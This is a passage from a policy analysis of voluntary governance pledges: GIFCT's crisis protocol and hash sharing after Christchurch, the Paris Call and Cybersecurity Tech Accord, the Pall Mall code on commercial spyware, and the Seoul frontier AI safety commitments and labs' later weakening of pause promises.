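New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, lists three linked crisis protocols created since the attack: the Call's own, a European one and one run by the industry. The industry protocol belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* traces the protocol to the companies' response to Christchurch.

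After an attack, GIFCT and its member companies first tell one another about the violence, often before they know whether a video is circulating. If the attacker's video is circulating, GIFCT's Operating Board, which the companies lead, decides whether to declare a *Perpetrator Content Incident*. If it does, GIFCT notifies all its members and the government of the country concerned. GIFCT has two other kinds of alert, one for attackers who were very active online but did not film the attack, and one for events that are still unclear.

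A member that finds the recording converts it into a *hash*, a string of numbers that identifies the video but cannot be used to recreate it. The company adds the hash, without any user data, to a shared database. When someone uploads the recording to a second platform, that platform computes a hash of the upload and compares it with the database. The second company is not obliged to remove a matching video. A human reviewer applies the company's own rules to it, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

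After an attack in Montreal on 22 June 2026, GIFCT declared an incident at 5:38 the next morning and closed it about 34 hours later, according to its *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Montreal* (2026). By then, members had added about six visually distinct items to the database. GIFCT ends an incident once members report few enough attempts to upload new versions of the content, and then holds a debriefing that includes outsiders.

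Edited copies can escape detection because editing changes their hashes. With the simplest kind of hash, altering a single pixel produces a completely different number. Other kinds describe how the picture looks, so similar videos get similar hashes. For example, a platform might use hashes made of 64 ones and zeros and count two videos as a match if they differ in no more than ten places. It would catch a compressed copy that differs in three places, but it would miss a mirrored copy with an added border if that copy differed in 25. Raising the limit to 25 would catch both copies but also flag many harmless videos.

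A company can add the edited version's hash too, but only after somebody finds it. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, nearly six per item, probably because of small edits and different hashing methods. More than a month after Christchurch, people were still finding re-edited copies on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. According to Bromell, one YouTube version just over two minutes long had 773,009 views, nearly 200 times as many as the original stream.

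The database also cannot stop a first broadcast, because no one has hashed the footage yet. When a post links to a video on another company's site, the platform can delete the post but not the video, so GIFCT has set up a way for members to send such links to the company that hosts the video.

### What it takes to join GIFCT

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Applicants must have a public ban on terrorist and violent extremist activity, let users report content and appeal against decisions, and be interested in new technical tools. They must also publish regular transparency reports, commit publicly to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and support civil society groups that oppose extremism. Staff give applicants free help to meet these conditions. In 2025, three platforms that GIFCT advised produced their first transparency reports.

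This gives companies a reason to improve without any threat of punishment. Hash sharing resembles the common plug in Abbott and Snidal's account of technical standards, because the database becomes more useful to each company as others contribute. But a company can join GIFCT without using the database. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use it or are connecting to it. The list does not include TikTok, Snap or Roblox, which all joined in 2025.

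The Call changed how GIFCT works. In September 2019 the founders agreed to make it an independent organisation with its own executive director and an advisory committee of outsiders. Companies kept control of the Operating Board, which YouTube chaired in 2025 and Meta in 2026. The database's scope also grew in 2019. Until then it had covered only groups on a UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so a white nationalist's video would not have qualified.

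### Comparing attacks

| Attack | Response | Known spread | In GIFCT's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Police alerted Facebook after nearly an hour | About 4,000 views of the stream; 1.5 million copies removed from Facebook in a day | 90,772 hashes |
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | GIFCT protocol activated, apparently the same day | Twitch removed the stream; edited copies appeared on Telegram | 32,258 hashes |
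| Buffalo, United States, May 2022 | GIFCT protocol activated, apparently the same day | No comparable figure | 46,280 hashes |
| Indiana, United States, May 2024 | No activation listed | Nearly 9 million views on X and Facebook in 48 hours | No label listed |
| San Diego, United States, May 2026 | GIFCT protocol activated the next day | At least three live viewers; a recording reached "gore" websites | About 110 distinct items in two days |

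These figures do not show whether companies have become faster. "Apparently" is in the table because GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists San Diego under 18 May, the day of the attack, although the activation came on the 19th. The activations for Halle and Buffalo may also have come later than the dates listed.

Hash totals count versions of a video, not viewers. The largest total, 119,764, is for a video that attackers released of a single murder in Udaipur, India, in 2022. There are only three hashes for the bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, which the attacker streamed. The San Diego figure counts distinct items that members added during the incident, whereas the earlier totals count every hash in the database at the end of 2025, so they don't show that San Diego's video spread less than Buffalo's.

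Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) credits the Call's crisis protocol with helping to achieve a "comprehensive takedown" after the Buffalo attack. The 46,280 hashes are consistent with a large effort by the companies, but they do not show how many people saw a copy before it was taken down.

In the more worrying Indiana case, a man streamed an attempted mass shooting at a grocery store, firing at Black shoppers and staff but hitting nobody. Ayad and Keneally (2024), in *Indiana livestreamed shooting proliferates on X and Facebook*, found dozens of full copies, some still online weeks later. The owners of X and Facebook both supported the Call and belonged to GIFCT at the time. GIFCT may not have activated its protocol because no one was hurt, but its current rules cover footage of attempted murder.

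In San Diego, two gunmen killed three people at an Islamic centre while on a video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One person on the call used a second phone to show the call to somebody on Discord, who recorded it, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. Signal cannot check encrypted calls against a shared database, and websites that collect gore have little reason to join one. GIFCT activated the protocol at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time the next day, at least eight hours after the attack, although its members were already exchanging information (GIFCT, 2026). The gunmen's manifesto appears to describe them as "sons" of the Christchurch attacker, who still had influence after platforms had spent seven years removing his video.

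GIFCT is using the protocol more often. It listed 28 activations in 2026 up to 10 November, compared with 14 in the whole of 2025. Ten of the 28 concerned footage made by attackers, up from two in 2025 and four in 2024. More attackers may be filming themselves, or GIFCT may have become more willing to use the protocol since it revised the rules in September 2025.

### Reviews, money and supporters

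No outside body inspects the Call's supporters. They discuss progress at summits, and a 2023 report for New Zealand's incoming prime minister claimed "substantial positive progress". In *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, Howell (2024) found that the report mainly showed that meetings had taken place. She pointed out that Google had built one of the tools the Call promoted, and thought Google would probably have built it without the Call. Her doubt about the tools is fair, but there is a stronger case that the Call influenced GIFCT's reform, which the founders agreed to about four months after the Paris summit, though the attack itself had already put the companies under pressure.

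New Zealand's government used to run the Call's secretariat. Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* describes a "spin-out" in 2023 that led to a fully independent foundation, which registered as a charity in May 2024. Press headlines collected in GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* report that taxpayer funding ended that year. In the year to March 2025 the foundation received NZ$3.72 million and spent NZ$2.25 million, according to the Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*.

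The Call's foundation gets some of its money from American philanthropies. The Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* records a grant of $1 million for two years from September 2024, and Carnegie awarded a new two-year grant in March 2026. Hewlett counted 56 governments and 19 online service providers as supporters, along with 13 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society groups, some of which advise the Call. The Call's foundation now works on crisis response and on how algorithms may radicalise people. It also partners with ROOST, a non-profit that develops free safety tools for platforms that cannot afford their own.

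### What the companies did after joining

Twitter helped to design the industry protocol. Its former head of public affairs, Kara Hinesley, recalled a meeting at the company's headquarters where lawyers and policy staff from the signatories worked through the idea with Ardern's team (Clark, 2024, *After the Christchurch attacks, Twitter made a deal with Jacinda Ardern*). Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X, in October 2022 and laid off about half of its 7,500 staff, including content moderation experts. In December 2022, Macron said Musk had confirmed that the company would stay in the Call. In April 2023, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, found Twitter accounts posting clips of the Christchurch attack video, according to NE Global's *Countering online extremism online*.

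In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator ordered Meta and X to remove the footage. Meta complied quickly, but X blocked the footage only in Australia and refused to remove it worldwide, arguing that the regulator was overreaching. The regulator took X to court. X was still listed as a supporter of the Call, but the Call's secretariat could only offer Australian officials advice and support. In 2025 X left GIFCT, which said the company wanted to focus on its own safety work. X lost access to a shared database but faced no penalty.

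Other companies have stayed, with varying enthusiasm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and Vimeo joined the Call in November 2023, at a meeting that Meta and Google missed. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reports that Macron criticised both for their absence. When Meta loosened its moderation rules in January 2025, the foundation's head, Paul Ash, said that Meta's policy on terrorist content had not changed. The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call* reports that he saw no "explicit signs" that technology firms were abandoning the goal. X left GIFCT later that year.

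### The free-expression objection

The Call's full title includes a promise to "eliminate" terrorist and violent extremist content online. Bromell argues that this is impossible without "draconian measures of censorship", though he does not think that excuses governments from acting. The problem is worse because the Call does not define such content. Howell counts it as a failure that people could still watch a protester's self-immolation outside the Israeli embassy in Washington. The video is shocking, but it is hard to call it terrorism, and a definition broad enough to include it would also cover a lot of war reporting.

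Defenders of the Christchurch Call can point to its text, which requires companies to respect freedom of expression and let users appeal. GIFCT adds that each company decides for itself what to do about a hash match. This is a good defense if reviewers look at the context, because a clip posted by a journalist can have the same hash as one posted by a supporter of the attack.

The public cannot check how well this works, since only GIFCT and companies that have signed an agreement can use the database. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour are for "glorification" of terrorist acts, which is often a matter of judgement. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of all hashes by the end of 2025, though most of that feedback agreed with the label. Companies also delete the original videos when their retention periods end, so a reviewer who doubts the label on a hash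 that is still in the database may have no original to check.

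## Letting anyone sign: the Paris Call and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 pledge, is open to states, local governments, companies and civil society groups, without the conditions that GIFCT sets for joining. More than 700 companies have signed it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, also from 2018, is for companies only. Neither pledge includes inspections.

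### A short list or a long one

Suppose an industry has 100 companies, of which 60 are careful and 40 careless. If all 100 sign a pledge that nobody checks, a customer who picks a signatory at random has a 60% chance of getting a careful company, the same as without the pledge. Now suppose that signatories must pass an audit, and that 45 careful companies join along with five careless ones that pass anyway. The customer's chance rises to 90%, but 35 of the 40 careless companies, which most need to change, have not signed.

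Private security has tried both approaches. More than 700 companies signed the Code, but ICoCA had only 142 company members in October 2023, according to *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024), a case study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Some of the signatories that weren't members may have closed or merged.

Checking also costs money. At ICoCA's budget per company, overseeing the Paris Call's 706 companies would cost about CHF 7.6 million a year.

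### What the companies promised

In June 2017 NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused nearly $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 45,000 computers. NotPetya used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly found and kept secret until hackers stole and leaked the tool for exploiting it. In *Going on the offensive*, an article for the Tech Accord, Bogaciov (2026) uses the case to argue that governments endanger everyone when they keep such flaws secret.

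Microsoft and 33 other companies and organisations, including Facebook, Oracle and Nokia, signed the Accord on 17 April 2018, Rappler reported. Apple, Google and Amazon did not, according to Digital Trends' *Tech companies pledge to not help governments pull off cyberattacks*. The signatories promised strong defence, help for users and developers, and cooperation with one another. They also promised "no offense", saying they would not help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere" (Cybersecurity Tech Accord).

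The word "innocent" is open to interpretation. A government that wants a company's help to break into a journalist's phone will probably describe the journalist as a suspect, and the company may have no way to check.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Macron launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018. Its nine principles cover the protection of people and infrastructure, the internet, elections, intellectual property, the spread of malicious tools, product security, basic "cyber hygiene", hacking back and international norms. According to EM360Tech, every EU member signed at the start, as did the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, but the United States and Australia did not. Russia and China did not sign then either. Google endorsed the Call, although it had not joined the Tech Accord.

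The launch figures below come from Rappler and the Council of Europe, and the later ones from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2025) and the Paris Call's website, *For trust and security in cyberspace*.

| Pledge | Supporters | At launch, 2018 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Accord | Companies | 34 | Over 155 |
| Paris Call | States | More than 50 | 81 |
| Paris Call | Local governments and other public authorities | Not stated | 36 |
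| Paris Call | Civil society and universities | 90 | 390 |
| Paris Call | Companies | 130 | 706 |

The United States and the European Union joined the Call in November 2021. The Paris Peace Forum put the total at 1,200 supporters when it announced that they had joined. The 2025 figures add up to 1,213, so the list had hardly grown since.

### Hacking back

One of the nine principles is to stop companies and other private actors from hacking back. DCAF's *The Privatization of Security and the Market for Cyber Tools and Services* (2019) describes hacking back as a form of active defence, which might mean spying on the source of an attack or shutting down the attacking system.

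A freight company that traces an intrusion to a server abroad, breaks in and wipes it could destroy the records of a dental clinic whose server the attackers had taken over. Bogaciov warns of this danger because attackers often route their operations through other people's systems. The clinic will notice that its records are gone, but it may blame the original attackers. The freight company has good reason to keep quiet, because breaking into computers is a crime in most countries. If it is found out, a prosecutor may be able to charge it under ordinary criminal law, whether or not it signed the Paris Call, but the Call offers the clinic no panel to complain to.

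A state would go against the principle by legalizing hacking back, which would be much easier to spot. Whether to do so is currently an open question in the United States, where an industry coalition led by the law firm Venable is trying to shape the legal framework for public-private cyber operations, according to PYMNTS's *New Coalition Targets Legal Framework for Public-Private Cyber Operations* (2026).

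The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's signatories oppose hacking back and endorse the Paris Call. But the Accord's statement on offensive cyber operations distinguishes private retaliation from disruption led by a government "under clear legal authority", which may include technical help from companies. This distinction is sensible when the police are taking down a criminal network. But it also lets a company help with an offensive operation and still say it has kept its promise, and each government decides what its own law allows.

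### Spreading hacking tools

Supporters of the Paris Call should also help stop the spread of malicious software. A state could break this principle by letting a company export spyware to a government that uses it on journalists, or by misusing such tools itself. Chatham House (2024) found that many states now buy hacking tools instead of developing their own, and often use them in ways that violate human rights law.

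These breaches are hard to notice because spyware is designed to leave its victim unaware, but several have come to light. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports significant abuses in Poland, Hungary and Greece. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* also lists misuse in Mexico and Spain. All five countries had backed the Call at its launch. The World Economic Forum (2018) named Mexico among the first supporters, and the other four belong to the EU.

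The Call has no procedure for dealing with such cases. In 2025 Poland, Hungary and Greece endorsed a second voluntary text, the Pall Mall code described below. Poland had a new government by then, so its signature may have marked a real change of policy, but this is harder to believe of Hungary and Greece.

The companies accused of the worst abuses, such as the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, are different from the software and security firms that lead these pledges. A pledge can therefore have many corporate signatories without including the few companies whose conduct caused the problem.

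### Do broad declarations build norms?

Supporters of the Paris Call argue that a rule becomes harder to deny as more governments and companies endorse it. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* says the Call can help put such rules into effect, but recommends concrete goals for each of its working groups, a liaison hub and more effort to reach Africa and Asia. Without concrete goals, the groups' work would have been difficult to judge.

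One objection to the Paris Call is that signatories give up nothing by signing. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's first-anniversary article, *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, praised the nine principles as ones that "every organization and government should be able to support", but a principle that every government can support is unlikely to change what any of them do. However, the United States did not sign for three years, and it would have had little reason to hold back if a signature meant nothing.

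The Call's influence on the United Nations is also hard to show. UN experts had already agreed in 2015 that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and Digital Watch's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) notes that the Call echoes another of the experts' findings, that international law applies online. The Call took these ideas from the UN and asked companies to support them too. The UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity held its first substantive meeting in July 2026 and set aside time for a dialogue with non-state groups, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Including these groups fits the Call's approach, but it is weak evidence that the Call led the UN to do so.

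The Tech Accord was still active in 2026, and its signatories met that July. It has published principles on "cyber mercenaries", which the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2023) defines as sellers of hacking capabilities that clients use to violate human rights. It also commented on the draft Pall Mall code. The Paris Call has been less active. In spring 2025 its home page still gave most prominence to the American and European signatures of 2021. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is a separate text. The strongest evidence of the Call's influence is a joint statement, published by the French Foreign Ministry, in which France and Britain describe the Pall Mall Process as building on it.

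### Specific duties for the hacking trade

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, undisclosed software flaws and hackers for hire. Panagiotopoulos reports that British intelligence believes about 100 countries have bought such products.

The organisers wanted a narrower group than the Paris Call's. Alexandra Paulus of SWP, a German research institute, told Panagiotopoulos that earlier diplomatic initiatives had gathered many states and "brought few results". The Process instead brings together a smaller group of like-minded states to work on one problem, including some that host spyware companies and others that have had abuses of their own. But Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, do not take part, and Paulus finds Spain's absence "striking".

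In April 2025 the participants agreed on *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which 27 governments now support. It is much more specific than the Paris Call. Under the code, a government that licenses the export of a hacking tool should limit it to one named user and a defined lawful purpose, and consider whether the buyer might use it for repression. When its own agencies use hacking tools, it should record who authorised their use and let a court or another independent body review the decision. The code also covers redress for victims and the risk that government hackers will misuse their skills after they leave.

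Many of the commitments are tentative, however. Of the code's 47 practices, 17 involve only "exploring opportunities". One of these concerns barring irresponsible suppliers from government contracts. Such a ban could hurt a spyware company badly, but a government could hold one meeting on the subject and say it had complied.

Like the Montreux Document, the code recalls existing international law and then lists good practices for states that buy or regulate a private service. Debargue and Bean, in *A New Code for Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, write that it drew on Montreux, but neither the code nor the founding declaration, *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), mentions Montreux. Stimson had recommended Montreux and ICoCA as models for cyberspace in 2024, and Allison Pytlak, who runs its cyber programme, attended the London conference, so the idea was at least being discussed. Stimson also wanted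 outside audits like ICoCA's, but the code has none.

### Guidelines that companies did not sign

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments endorsed guidelines for commercial hacking firms, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). The endorsers included Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, but 43 countries had sent representatives to the conference. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They should also "consider" remedies for victims.

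The Pall Mall guidelines set out specific duties but carry no penalties, and although governments endorsed them, no company has promised to perform those duties. The Paris Call has hundreds of company signatories but gives them few specific duties. The private security Code combined company signatories with specific duties. Any pressure on hacking companies will have to come from governments that buy their tools or license their exports.

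A supplier's signature might achieve little anyway. Campaigners worry that companies like NSO could use the Process to repair their reputations and soften the effect of sanctions. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the Process would not consult companies under sanctions. That is probably the right choice, but the firms that attended the first conference, such as Google, Microsoft and the British security company NCC Group, were not the ones that had caused the alarm.

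Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, objects to the approach because rules for responsible use imply that governments will keep using spyware. In her view, Pall Mall moves states from denying that they use it to "an embrace of use". She has a point, since the code bans no type of tool. But about 100 countries already have these products, and few of the governments that buy them would probably have supported a complete ban.

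Civil society groups had asked for stronger duties, including compulsory "kill switches" that would let a supplier disable a tool after selling it, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Pytlak told Starks that human rights had gained importance relative to national security during the negotiations. She also said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing and no real reporting mechanism. France and Britain hold quarterly workshops for governments that support the code and plan to monitor progress. Paulus doubts that many governments will accept outside scrutiny, because they regard hacking tools as important to national security.

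## Having AI developers sign directly: the Seoul commitments

The Pall Mall guidelines set out what hacking companies should do, but contain no pledge for them to make. Sixteen AI developers did make pledges, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to limit severe risks from their most capable models, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government, which hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, called this "a world first", but neither host took on any duties of its own.

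Just before the French summit, the number of signatories grew to twenty. MLex (2025) named the new signatories as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

### What the companies promised

The text sets three outcomes: companies should manage the risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it. AGORA's copy details these outcomes in eight numbered commitments.

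| Commitment | The company will | Room it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment, and before and during training | Assessments around training are only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models cross them | The company chooses the thresholds |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | No minimum safeguards |
| IV | Go ahead only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds | The company judges the remaining risk |
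| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
| VI | Keep to I–V and give staff the job and the resources | "Sufficient" resources are undefined |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments | It may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play | They may play none |

Under commitment II, a company should seek advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and explain how it chose the thresholds. Suppose a new model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen but cannot help an expert design a new one. A developer whose threshold is helping novices make known pathogens must add safeguards before release, while one whose threshold is helping experts design new pathogens can release the model as it is. Both may have kept commitment II.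 The text does at least require that outsiders or staff be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Commitment IV concerns the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so a company can release a dangerous model if the safeguards work. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This is the strictest promise in the document, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But the company itself estimates the risk, tests the safeguards and decides whether better ones are possible.

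The transparency commitments are looser. Under VII, a company can withhold commercial information if publishing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should share fuller details with trusted actors, such as the government of the country where it is headquartered. None of the twenty companies is headquartered in Britain, so Britain has no special claim to those details, even though it co-hosted the summit. Under VIII, a company must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess its models and its compliance, so it could comply by stating that they do not.

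A clause before the numbered commitments affects all of them. Because the science is young, companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. They don't need approval or have to give advance notice. Some flexibility was sensible, since a test that seemed demanding in 2024 could be useless two years later. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low.

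The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company that has fallen behind could argue that none of its models qualifies, though it would still be committed to publishing a safety framework.

Nobody inspects the signatories, takes complaints about them or can expel them. Critics who thought Google had broken the commitments with its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could only complain in public.

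### Who published a framework

The easiest promise to check is the one with a deadline, which was to publish a framework by the French summit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the summit, the list showed that seven of the twenty companies had published nothing. Three of the seven, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined only days before the deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The other eleven had published frameworks, and ten of them were among the original sixteen companies, which had nine months to do so.

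By December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework, bringing the total to twelve. METR still listed six companies without one: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

At least two of the six were still missing in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, did not grade the other four. Mistral objected to the index as a whole, telling Axios that its method penalises open models, which customers can adapt with their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but the Seoul text Mistral signed has no exemption for open models.

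### What the frameworks contain

Some of the twelve frameworks leave out elements that the commitments ask for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all three. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the core of commitments II and IV. The Canadian company Cohere had none of the three. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk directly, so the missing capability thresholds may not be a breach. The absence of any conditions for stopping is harder to excuse.

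SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, produced a more detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each of the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a supporting quotation and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

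They also calculated that a company whose framework copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring tolerable risk | 17% | 39% |

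The widest gap is in governance, which should be among the easier parts to fix because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without a scientific advance. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even a company that adopted the industry's best practices would score low on analysis, lower than in any other area.

These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which are much less demanding than the nuclear industry's standards. The study also scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Two of its findings still bear on the commitments. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a model had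 crossed such a threshold. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although publishing the reasons is the only condition the commitments place on changes.

### The promises to pause

The index appeared in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements METR looked for.

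Axios noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The companies' own statements are therefore a useful check.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safety measures fall behind (2023) | Commits to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors (2026) |
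| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk stays above "high" after safeguards (2023) | Still halts at the "Critical" level, but may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting development and deployment | "Effectively voided", in the index's judgement (2026) |
| Meta | "Stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Weakened, in the index's judgement (2026) |

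The finding is correct for Anthropic. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old promises into plans for the company and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans whatever others do, and they include keeping its present protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

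The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, and it must then match their safety. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. Outside these two situations, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

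OpenAI made a smaller change to its promise, more than a year before the index came out, and still committed to stopping development. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported that a model could continue in development only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule two months later. If a model reaches the Critical level, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

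OpenAI did add a new way to lower its standards. It may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared. "Weakened" is a fair description, though the conditions are stricter than some of the criticism suggests.

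The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development and deployment in both companies' frameworks, including Meta's plain statement that "we will stop development". Either the companies changed their frameworks in the following months or the index's reviewers judged the same wording more strictly.

### Why the companies changed their promises

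Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In some cases it could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and a company that is unsure finds it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might not have been able to meet the higher levels of the old policy. For example, a RAND study had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

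These rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI similarly argues that once a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk.

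The argument has some merit, but it applied equally in May 2024, when commitment IV was meant to address it. When sixteen companies promise to stop at their thresholds, each has some reason to expect the others to stop too, but only if they can see one another's conduct. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether its competitors are being careful. An inspector could have supplied some of this information, but the Seoul commitments did not provide for one.

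### Do the changes breach the commitments?

Commitment IV requires a company to stop if the risk is above its threshold and no safeguard can bring it down. It does not mention competitors. Under Anthropic's new policy, the company could find that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world and still go ahead, partly because rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway. Its board and an independent trust would have to approve the decision. The "evolve" clause may not allow such a decision, because it covers companies' *approaches* to managing risk, and giving up the duty to stop looks more like a change to the promise itself.

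In the companies' defence, the clause describes those approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include paragraph IV. Anthropic published its new policy with a long explanation and has logged every later revision, which is all that the clause requires. Companies may also consider "other relevant risk factors" when they set thresholds. A company could define intolerable risk by how much danger its model adds to that from other companies' models, in which case a reckless rival would make the threshold harder to cross. A company that changes its rules for an extreme case also has not yet developed a model that breaches them.

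The companies have the better case on the wording, since the clause is so broad. But if a company can withdraw its promise to stop by explaining why, commitment IV has little force when stopping becomes expensive. The earlier formula, *p × L > G*, helps to explain what happened. Anthropic announced the change itself, so discovery was certain, but the company could evidently bear the loss that followed.

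Some observers judged Anthropic more harshly. Williams and Freund, writing for the institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treat the old promise to pause as a real commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make them if Anthropic cannot. These critics mostly judge Anthropic by its own policy, not by the Seoul commitments. Admitting that a promise is unrealistic before it comes due has some merit. The new policy also adds a public report on the company's risks every three to six months, with outside review of some of those reports. It keeps a roughly annual third-party check on whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. These measures make it easier to see what the company is doing but cannot force it to stop.

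### OpenAI nears its own threshold

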